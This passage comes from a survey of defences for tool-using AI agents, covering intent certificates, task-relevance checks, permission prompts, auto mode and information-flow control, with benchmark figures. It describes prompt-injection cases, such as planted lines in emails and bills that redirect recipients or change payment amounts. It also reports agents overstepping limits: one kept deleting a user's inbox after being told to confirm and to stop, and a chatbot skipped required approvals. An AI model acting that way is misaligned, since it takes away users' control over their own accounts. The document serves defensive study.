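Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded runs to find out whether stricter limits would remove the unsafe drafts. They converted the limits into a standard form and rejected calls whose limits were inadequate. This reduced the unsafe drafts from 40 to 0, but it also reduced the useful ones from 36 to 15, or from 33.33% to 13.89% of legitimate runs. They wrote the stricter rules after studying the failures, so the rules might do less well against new attacks.

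The absence of unsafe actions is also only partly due to the certificates. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models on OpenPort without certificates. In an earlier scripted test of 176 tasks, OpenPort alone prevented every unsafe execution, largely by turning risky changes into drafts. Adding certificates written by the researchers removed the unnecessary high-risk tools and the drafts that exceeded the request. The enforcement therefore works when the certificate is right. Stronger models may write better certificates, but this study does not show how much better.

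### Policies, relevance and an agent's job

Other systems check an agent's actions against a policy written for the task, the user's request, or the job the agent was installed to do.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that uses a language model to write a policy for each user request. The model receives the request and some trusted context, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, and writes rules for each tool, with a reason for each rule. An ordinary program enforces the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send mail only from the user's account, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow the agent to delete anything.

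In a test of Conseca on 20 office tasks, each run five times, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion, and none with a policy that prohibited all changes. Another test included a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one planted email.

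Conseca keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. This prevents a stranger's email from changing the policy, but the policy still depends on that model's judgement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca undermines its guarantees by assuming the policy-writing model is safe.

Task Shield uses a language model to check whether each action contributes to the user's goal (Jia, Qin and colleagues, *The Task Shield*, 2024). The model extracts instructions from messages, tool calls and tool results, then scores each one from 0 to 1 against each of the user's requests. Task Shield adds up the scores and blocks a tool call if the total is 0. For example, if the user asks for an email to Alice confirming a meeting and the agent addresses it to Bob, Task Shield blocks the call because it contributes nothing to the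 user's request.

Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest of three AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed 69.79% of its legitimate tasks while under attack, up from 50.08%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted it.

But relevance is a weak test of permission. Sending the salary table to the hosted service helps produce the report, so it could earn a positive score even though the office never agreed to share the salaries. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield as a test of relevance that does not itself grant authority. The scoring model also reads text that attackers may have written, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for Task Shield could mislead the model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes how attackers can present an instruction as high-priority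 information that the agent should pass on.

Intent Preservation, which Microsoft researchers proposed in November 2026, uses the agent's job as the standard. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, build an Intent Profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, in that order of priority. The profile lists the agent's mission, tasks, tools, permitted data and prohibited behaviour. The user's request is not part of it, because a user might be mistaken or malicious. A run preserves intent if

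*C*(*a_t*, *h_t*, *P*) = 1 for every step *t*,

where *a_t* is the agent's action, *h_t* is the context at that step and *P* is the profile. The function *C* equals 1 when the action fits the profile. No program can calculate *C* perfectly, so the researchers use language models to estimate it.

They tested this on 887 synthetic interactions with 35 agents. A classifier had to sort requests into four categories: legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse, and attacks. Its macro-F1 score was 45% when it read the original policies and configuration and 79% when it read the profile. Macro-F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms and weights the four categories equally. Most of the gain came from innocent requests outside the agent's job, where F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

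Copty and colleagues also tried to detect successful attacks in 10,536 recorded AgentDojo runs. Their profile-based monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.949, meaning it would score a randomly chosen successful attack as riskier than a randomly chosen other run about 95% of the time. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares actions with the user's request, achieved 0.909. At a fixed alarm threshold, however, 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, compared with 75.9% for the profile-based monitor, and AlignmentCheck had the better F1 score. Only 97 runs were free of attacks, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary use. The profile-based monitor also judges runs after they finish, which is too late to stop an email to Bob.

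A third experiment used the profile to rewrite or block inputs before an agent saw them. In simulated responses, this produced the right outcome 85% of the time, compared with 78% for DataFilter, an existing filter. The two did equally well on attacks, but the profile did better on innocent requests outside the agent's job.

Task Shield would let a reporting assistant plan its user's holiday, but under an Intent Profile the request would fall outside the assistant's job. Because sending reports to colleagues is part of that job, the profile might allow an email to Bob that Task Shield would block. An organisation that wants both protections needs to apply both checks.

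Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found none that used model-based checks against the user's prompt. More direct methods were common. Written policies, limits on what an agent can reach, and approval of individual actions each appeared in at least 14 of the systems.

### Requests that leave something out

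Wang and colleagues explain this caution by saying that users' requests are often too vague to check anything against. "Fix this bug" does not specify which files an agent may change, and "Read the file and follow its instructions" may authorize any instructions an attacker has put in the file.

A better model can interpret some vague requests correctly, but it can't recover information the user never gave. If the user asks the assistant to "send the report to the team", the right recipients may depend on whether the team includes an outside contractor. Zhu and Wang handle low confidence by offering fewer tools, producing a draft or asking for clarification. Asking is the surest of these, although it takes time and attention.

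A clear request can also lead to steps that nobody mentioned. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive. If the initial plan includes the mail tool but omits the drive, a strict check stops the agent from finishing the task. ToolFence instead requests an additional grant for the missing tool and checks the tool's arguments on every call.

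In a harder example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to log in to a website, and the site emails the user a code and displays an instruction for the agent to fetch it. The user never mentioned the mailbox, but the login cannot succeed without the code. A phishing site could display the same instruction, so a system should not allow the step just because it would help with the login. A cautious system could let the agent read one message from the site the user named and enter the code only on that site. The site's instruction would explain why the agent needs access, but permission would have to come from the user or from a rule the user had already accepted.

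### What a source may decide

The login code illustrates a principle that Wei and Xiong state as "Context informs; grants authorize." Some information helps an agent choose among the actions a grant allows, while other information can change the grant itself.

Zhou and Zhang apply this distinction to the office task. The user has authorized the assistant to send the summary to Alice, so looking up her address in a trusted company directory carries out a choice the user has already made. If one of the records contains an instruction to copy Bob, following it would add a recipient the user hasn't chosen. The assistant may use facts from the record in the summary, but it may not choose recipients based on the record.

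A source may be authorized to set one detail of an action but not another. In another *ToolFence* example, a user states how much to pay and asks the agent to take the recipient's name from a bill. The bill may determine the recipient but not the amount. If a line planted in the bill changed the amount, the agent would still use the same two tools as for the legitimate payment, so a check on the tools alone would miss the change.

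| Source | What it may determine | What it may not determine |
|---|---|---|
| Approved record | facts in the summary | who receives the summary |
| Company directory | Alice's address | whether to add Bob |
| Bill | the recipient of the payment | the amount, if the user has stated it |
| Reviewer | whether the summary is ready | whether to send it to anyone except Alice |

An agent can take the wrong value from a trusted source. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 such cases in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. In one, the user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. Checking only whether the value came from a trusted source allowed all 50 errors. Their system, IntentFlow, which also compares the value with what the user authorized, allowed none.

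IntentFlow completed all 50 legitimate tasks in the same test because it uses a separate list to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. A stricter check that accepted only values written word for word in the request also stopped every error, but it refused 16 of the legitimate tasks. Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow the correct interpretation of each request, so these figures measure enforcement and not its ability to interpret requests. They also compiled the list by hand. Anyone who could change an entry could redirect the summary without changing the user's grant.

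Limiting the form of an answer does not solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source only whether a draft has approval for release, yes or no. A one-word answer has no room for a planted instruction to forward the inbox, but a "yes" may still cause a confidential report to be sent outside the company. The system must therefore check whether the source is entitled to approve the release. The reviewer is entitled if the user or the office has given them that role, but the hosted service that formatted the tables is not.

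Wei and Xiong would assign these roles by where information comes from, never by what it contains. The system would therefore still treat a document that announces the reviewer's approval as a document, not as the reviewer's approval. It also has to check where the document's text originated, not just which tool fetched it, because a trusted retrieval tool can return text that an attacker wrote (*Agenra*, 2026).

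An agent can still adapt to what it finds. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca does not handle requests such as "do the tasks in my manager's email" well, because the policy-writing model cannot see the untrusted email. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a user could authorize such adaptation in advance by letting the agent use a manager's task list to select from a fixed set of actions. The list could then determine which report the agent prepares first, but it could not add a payment to the set.

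### When every step serves the task

An agent can serve the user's task at every step and still do more than the user meant to allow. This is why checking actions one at a time did little to limit disclosure in the calendar experiment by Pandey and colleagues. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a similar gap in Conseca, which judges each action without considering earlier ones, even though hundreds of individually harmless emails can flood an inbox.

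The retail incident Banerjee describes presents the same difficulty. Reading transactions and writing to the ledger are both normal parts of reconciling accounts, so a check on each step might have approved them. Banerjee proposes comparing the sequence of actions with what the task normally involves, but this could flag a legitimate new combination or miss a harmful one that looks routine.

The best reply is that a user's intent covers the overall result as well as the individual steps. A grant can therefore include limits on the whole task, such as how many free slots the agent may disclose or which records may contribute to a message. The cumulative guard in the calendar experiment enforced such a limit. This answers the objection when someone can state the limit and the system can measure progress towards it.

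However, users rarely state such limits. Someone who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting does not usually say how much of their calendar it may reveal. The models in Zhu and Wang's study often failed to extract limits that users had stated, and unstated limits are even harder to infer. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

Dividing a task among several certificates can make total disclosure harder to limit. Each certificate might permit a small disclosure, and a count that restarts with every new certificate would miss the total. The gateway would need to keep one count for the whole task.

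There is also no agreed definition of when an action serves a purpose. Michael Carl Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing say that an action serves a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose. By that standard, uploading the salary table could serve the purpose of preparing the report. Pandey and colleagues instead compare what an agent discloses in different runs, so checking a single run is not enough, and they regard reconciling the two definitions as an open problem. In the salary case, an office can avoid waiting for an answer by prohibiting the upload, whatever purpose the assistant gives.

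## Asking people for permission

An office that has not prohibited the upload can require the assistant to ask before it sends the salary table. Wang and colleagues found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. Approval works only if the host holds the call until somebody answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was text in the model's context, and no other program enforced it.

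### What the person sees

A request for approval can cover one call, a session, a lasting category of actions or a complete plan. In the office task, the requests might look like this:

| Approval covers | What the person sees | What the request leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One call | "Send table 3 to the formatting service?" | what the assistant has read and what it will do next |
| A session | "Let the assistant use the formatting service until this session ends?" | which tables it will send |
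| A standing rule | "Sending data outside the office: allow, ask or never?" | which future tasks the rule will affect |
| A plan | a list of steps, with records, services and recipients | what the assistant will find on the way |

Approving calls one at a time shows the user each action in detail but little of how the actions fit together. Suppose the assistant asks to open an annex, and the user agrees because the report may need it. Ten prompts later, it asks to send table 3 for formatting, and she agrees because formatting seems harmless. Neither prompt shows that table 3 came from the annex and lists salaries. Parkinson and colleagues point out that approval systems rarely take into account what an agent already holds or how often it has asked.

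Session approvals and standing rules reduce the number of prompts by authorizing calls before anyone has seen them. The permissions they grant also tend to grow, and Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to narrow them after users had clicked "always allow".

Reviewing an agent's plan for approval can show a person which tools and data the agent will combine before it does so. Lecture slides from UT Austin use the instruction "fix grades and notify everyone" as an example. An agent that starts this task with live credentials discovers the students, grades and recipients as it goes. In the safer design, the agent first prepares the exact changes, and a person approves a digest (a short fingerprint) of those changes. The software checks that the changes still match the digest before making them.

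Approving a plan in advance suits the last step of the office task, sending a finished summary to Alice. It suits the earlier steps less well because the assistant has to open the records to learn which annexes it needs. The user must then either approve every revision of the plan or approve something broad enough to cover the revisions, which brings back the problem with session approvals.

### How often people say yes

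Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic figures reported by WorkOS, which sells authorization software.

A 93% approval rate for permission prompts doesn't by itself show that approval fatigue is real, although WorkOS thinks it should end the debate. Careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if 93% of the requests were harmless. The rate at which people catch bad requests is more informative, and in Anthropic's tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

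Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the tool that runs commands on their machine. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

### Letting a model answer

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead, and safeguards check actions before they run. The user's own permission rules still apply first, except for rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one permitting every Python command. Auto mode sets those rules aside because they would let commands skip the check.

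Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so downloading a stranger's code does not let the stranger choose how the agent gets approval.

Auto mode caught 89% of the disguised commands in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also reported serious unintended harm in 2.4% of sessions with auto mode, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. The two groups of sessions may have involved different users and work, so the mode may not account for the whole difference.

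Anthropic, as quoted by WorkOS, says the classifier looks for "approval-shaped evidence" but does not check whether the user consented to everything the action could affect. Anthropic also calls auto mode "arguably a regression" compared with careful manual review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode therefore seems to be an improvement for people who approve prompts without reading them, but it may be worse for people who do read them.

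### How current agents present and enforce permissions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. They checked whether each system required little work from the user, grounded its rules in formal methods, and enforced them deterministically. Every system had at least one of these features, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later.

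They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by connecting accounts or folders, trying each permission setting, and then revoking access. These agents usually either asked often or let a model decide with little explanation:

- ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.
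- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clearly marked setting for review by a model, which was off by default. Users could turn it on only for all tools at once.
- Claude's chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had set that action to "Needs approval". The browser log showed that Claude had marked the call as not requiring approval.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and users could not revoke that access within the app.

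Michael and Roesner reproduced the Claude result at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Companies change these products often, so the details may be out of date. The Claude case still shows that a setting's label may not match what the software enforces.

### Predicting what a user would say

If people tire of answering permission requests, a program could learn from their earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, choosing between "always", "yes this time", "no this time" and "never". Five questions included data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that the agent might ask for too much.

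Almost all participants (97.0%) shared more data than the task required at least once. They shared the extra data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from two parts. A language model read the person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as their age group and how much they valued privacy. A second program suggested answers based on people who had made similar choices. Together, the two parts predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where the predictor was most confident, but a system that relied only on those predictions would still have to ask the person about the other three-quarters.

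The test excluded cases where people wanted to decide each time, leaving only "always" and "never" answers. About 69% of these were "always", so approving every request would have been about 69% accurate. The predictor was 66.9% accurate when it had no history for a person, though it was still better at withholding data than a program that approved everything. A history of one to four requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. With full histories, it would have shared 15.2% of the items that people said never to share.

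Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, so a perfect predictor would also reproduce their habit of sharing too much. The predictor works best for people whose choices are consistent. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and rarely in others, it was right only 49.0% of the time.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of involving the user, using a common platform for testing permission designs. The researchers ran each design in three scenarios with three simulated users. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. The simulations included fatigue, but they cannot show how quickly real people tire.

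### Rules that people write themselves

Yan tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

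One group approved every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
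| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person, in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the screened group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

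Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since no necessary action used any, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

The study doesn't explain why the rule-writers had a higher approval rate. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, so the number of prompts probably isn't the reason. Their prompts covered only actions they had set to "ask", which makes the approval rates hard to compare directly. Nothing real was at stake for participants. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the original sample gave a similar result.

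Plain-language rules also need a program to match them to tools. Yan's model-based classifier, which the experiment did not use, assigned tools to categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation where users had chosen "never" for a category, it failed to block 14% of the tools in that category.

### Inferring a wish or letting the user state it

Wang and colleagues argue that systems should rely mainly on what users state. An ordinary program can check a rule that lets an agent read one project folder, and the result is always the same. To decide whether reading a password file would help fix a web application, a model has to infer the user's circumstances, and an attacker's text can influence that inference. Sometimes only the user has the missing fact. Brigham and colleagues give the example of a person who emails to ask for details of a family reunion, where only the user can say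 whether that person is a relative.

Wang and colleagues also cite the products they examined, none of which left this judgement to a model alone. That evidence is weaker now that Claude Code starts in auto mode. In any case, the popularity of approval prompts shows what companies chose to build, and the experiments suggest that prompts often fail to protect people.

The argument for inferring what people want instead of asking them is that people state their wishes poorly. In Yan's study, the screening model referred all seven excessive actions to participants, along with three necessary ones. Participants then approved 46.1% of the excessive actions. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven excessive actions, but also the three necessary ones. Excessive actions got through in this study because participants approved them, but one scripted day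 without an attacker cannot show that models generally judge better than people.

Stated rules are therefore better for limits that the user knows in advance, such as sending the summary only to Alice. Inference is more useful for deciding which of the remaining calls to ask the user about. As with an intent certificate, inference should only be able to narrow the permissions the user has granted.

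### Asking only when the grant would grow

A system can also ask less often by recording what the user has already approved. Let *G* be the access approved so far and *N* the access the next call needs. If *N* ⊆ *G*, the call runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the system asks only about *N* \ *G*, the missing access. Progent similarly holds an expanded policy for approval.

*AC4A* (2026) shows the user which permissions are missing when it denies a request. For example, a user who has already approved access to July's calendar could be asked to approve only August. Users can also describe a permission in ordinary language and review the formal version before it takes effect. However, permissions can overlap, so removing one may leave the same access available under another. A user who wants to revoke access needs to see everything in *G*, not just a list of past approvals.

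The main design choice is which later calls one approval should cover. In AgentScope's *permission system*, part of a framework for building agents, a user who accepts a suggested rule approves identical calls in future. The rule allows little that the user hasn't already seen, but it may not prevent many permission prompts because an agent rarely sends the same message twice. Conleash, a system Yan describes, reuses an approval for calls within set limits on the tool and its arguments.

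Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. Once the user confirmed a rule for Alice, for example, messages to her would go out without a prompt, but a message to Bob would still require one. Confirmation matters because, as Yan notes from the Janus simulations, a rule drawn from one decision may not suit the next case.

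None of this solves the salary table problem if the system compares only access. Once the user has approved the annex and the formatting service, both are in *G*, and the upload goes ahead without a prompt. To prompt the user before the upload, the host would need a record that table 3 came from the annex.

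## Restrictions that travel with the data

Permission to read a document controls only whether the assistant may open it. Once the assistant has opened the annex, table 3 is text in the model's context. The assistant can then copy the table, add up its columns or restate it in a sentence, and the annex's access control list does not apply to the results.

Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data itself. Each piece of data carries a label recording how secret or trustworthy it is, and anything a program derives from the data inherits the label. Wei and Xiong trace this idea to the secrecy models of the 1970s. They consider it exactly what a system needs to stop an agent from removing the restrictions on a confidential document by running it through a summarization tool.

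### Two labels and one summary

Dorothy Denning put the idea into mathematical form in 1976. Her model arranges labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

where ⊔ stands for the join. Systems for agents usually track secrecy and trust separately. On the secrecy scale, "secret" is stricter than "public". On the trust scale, "untrusted" is stricter than "trusted", because untrusted data has fewer permitted uses.

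Suppose the assistant summarizes a confidential record together with a web page that anyone could have edited:

| | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record | secret | trusted |
| Web page | public | untrusted |
| Summary of both | secret | untrusted |

The summary takes the stricter label of each kind, so it has more restrictions than either source. The assistant can't publish it, because it may contain facts from the record. The assistant also can't use it to decide who receives an email, because it may contain an instruction from the web page. The labels depend only on the inputs, so the summary would still count as secret even if every word of it came from the web page.

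Labeling data with a set of permitted readers is often more useful than labeling it "secret". If the user, the reviewer and Alice may read the record and everyone may read the web page, the join of the two labels is the intersection of the two sets, so only those three may read the summary. The assistant could send it to Alice but not to Bob.

### CaMeL writes the plan before it reads the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the mechanism. In the office task, it would work like this:

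1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the records.
2. It writes a short Python program that reads the approved records, has them summarized and emails the result to Alice.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the records in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
4. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the records and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an instruction in a record cannot make it send anything.
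5. The interpreter notes that the summary depends on the records. Before calling the mail tool, it checks the arguments and their origins against a policy, such as a rule that Alice must be allowed to read the records.

If a record contains the line "also copy Bob", the line may distort the summary, but it cannot add a recipient, because the program's only command for sending mail names Alice. Data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one. The interpreter also records that table 3 came from the annex, which the approval prompts did not show, so a rule that keeps the annex inside the office would block the upload.

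A fixed program can still be too permissive. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task that asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. Attacks succeeded this way when the policy checks were switched off. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where a program's data can go.

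### Fides carries labels through the agent's loop

An agent that must write its whole program first cannot easily adapt to what it finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

Fides keeps a label for the model's whole context, which normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, Fides compares the result's label with the context's. If adding the result would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its old label.

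The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents and store the answer in a new variable. If neither is enough, the model can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the context and tightens the context's label for the rest of the run.

Fides checks each tool call before running it. For an action with consequences, the policy can require that the model chose the action in a trusted context. For a call that sends data, it can require that every recipient be authorized to read that data. Each argument has its own label, so the policy for a mail tool could require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted summary as the message body.

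The design also considers how much information a value can carry. If the model needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. A policy may let that answer influence an action, although a wrong "yes" can still do harm, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of approving a report for release.

### What the two systems achieved on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Progent and Task Shield also reported results. The original version, *AgentDojo* (2024), contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's instruction where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks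 in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program, rather than a language model, then judges the outcome by checking the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money has moved.

Costa and colleagues ran Fides with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 planted instructions. Fides with its checks on carried out none, after the researchers had examined three cases that the benchmark scored as successes. The checks reduced the amount of legitimate work the agents completed, as these results without attacks show:

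| Tasks completed (%) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, labels and checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered part of the loss in all but the travel tasks. Many of those tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so hiding the data brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

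Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on, though these rates are imprecise because the banking set has only 16 different tasks. With checks on, no attack succeeded in the 231 attacked runs that finished, but with checks off, only one succeeded in 240. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from writing the plan before reading the data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task, so the remaining 47 are a better test of the policies.

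AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too easy to block, so zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for a new system than it was in 2024. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because current frontier models resist the benchmark's standard attacks without any defence.

### Labels that only get stricter

The second row of the table shows the main drawback of information-flow control. An ordinary agent reads everything into one context. Each new item can tighten the context's label, and nothing the agent reads later can loosen it.

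Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is the level of trust. Combining two labels gives

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

Suppose the assistant reads a record open to the user, the reviewer and Alice, and then an annex open only to the user and the reviewer. The intersection no longer includes Alice, so from then on the assistant can't send her anything it writes, even a summary that uses only the record. If it then opens a stranger's email, it also loses every tool that requires a trusted context. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor has the same problem with its session-wide ratings.

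More precise labels would help. Costa and colleagues describe a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, regenerates the answer from those messages alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. A summary that did not use the annex could then avoid the annex's restrictions, but a summary that used it would still carry them.

Someone therefore has to be able to relax a label deliberately. Declassification permits the release of specified secret information, while endorsement permits untrusted data to influence a protected decision. In the office task, the reviewer's approval could declassify the finished summary for Alice, and the user could endorse an emailed task list after checking it herself.

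Attackers may try to trigger these exceptions. Robust declassification requires the decision to release data to be made in a trusted context, so that an instruction in a web page can't cause the release. Fides can enforce such a rule by allowing a disclosure that the readers' label forbids only if the model chose it before reading any untrusted data.

### Finding a permitted way to continue

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a planning system that builds on Fides and tries to avoid blocked calls. Prudentia shows the model the label of its context and the policy on each tool. Before the model opens a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

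Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving actions. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a protected tool. If the user endorses the email before the model reads it, the context stays trusted and the ten calls need no further approval. Otherwise, she has to approve each call.

On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides (73.2% versus 75.7%) but needed about half as many interventions (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks).

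These figures assume that people approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones, but the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect that. Endorsement makes each answer matter more, because a user who endorses the to-do list without noticing a planted eleventh item also authorizes that item. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because the decision to release private information depends so much on the situation that they preferred to ask the user about each call.

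APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, treats a blocked call as a problem with a limited set of solutions. Before running a call, it works out the label the call would produce, which matters for tools that read and send in one operation. In one test scenario, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checks only the current context would let the call through because the context does not yet contain anything secret.

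When APPA blocks a call, it looks for a permitted way to proceed. It may still be possible to complete a missing prerequisite, such as a review. An authority, which may be a person or a program, can approve that exact call without loosening any label. A trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also do the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and label. Suppose a support agent must read a public bug report and then update an internal database. Before opening the report, the agent specifies the form of the answer: a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The branch reads the report, returns those three values and is then discarded, so no free text reaches the main context. An attacker could still make the branch return the wrong severity. APPA treats the values as trusted only if the organisation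 has decided in advance to accept that risk.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multistep office scenarios. It completed 87–91% of runs, and no attack succeeded in 600. With one of the models, completion fell to 35.0% without the suggested routes and to 56.5% without branches, so the ability to recover accounts for much of the result. Two configurations of Fides completed 36–46% of runs and allowed 26–35% of attacks. The comparison favors APPA, however, because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues gave Fides could not express several of the scenarios' rules, such as sending a document exactly once. On a second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64–77% of runs.

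### Disclosures that outlast a task

Labels in CaMeL and Fides last for one task. A user who asks an agent to check her in for a flight may give the airline her passport number. A week later, she may ask the agent to send the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, but it arrives as a new document, without the label the number had in the first task.

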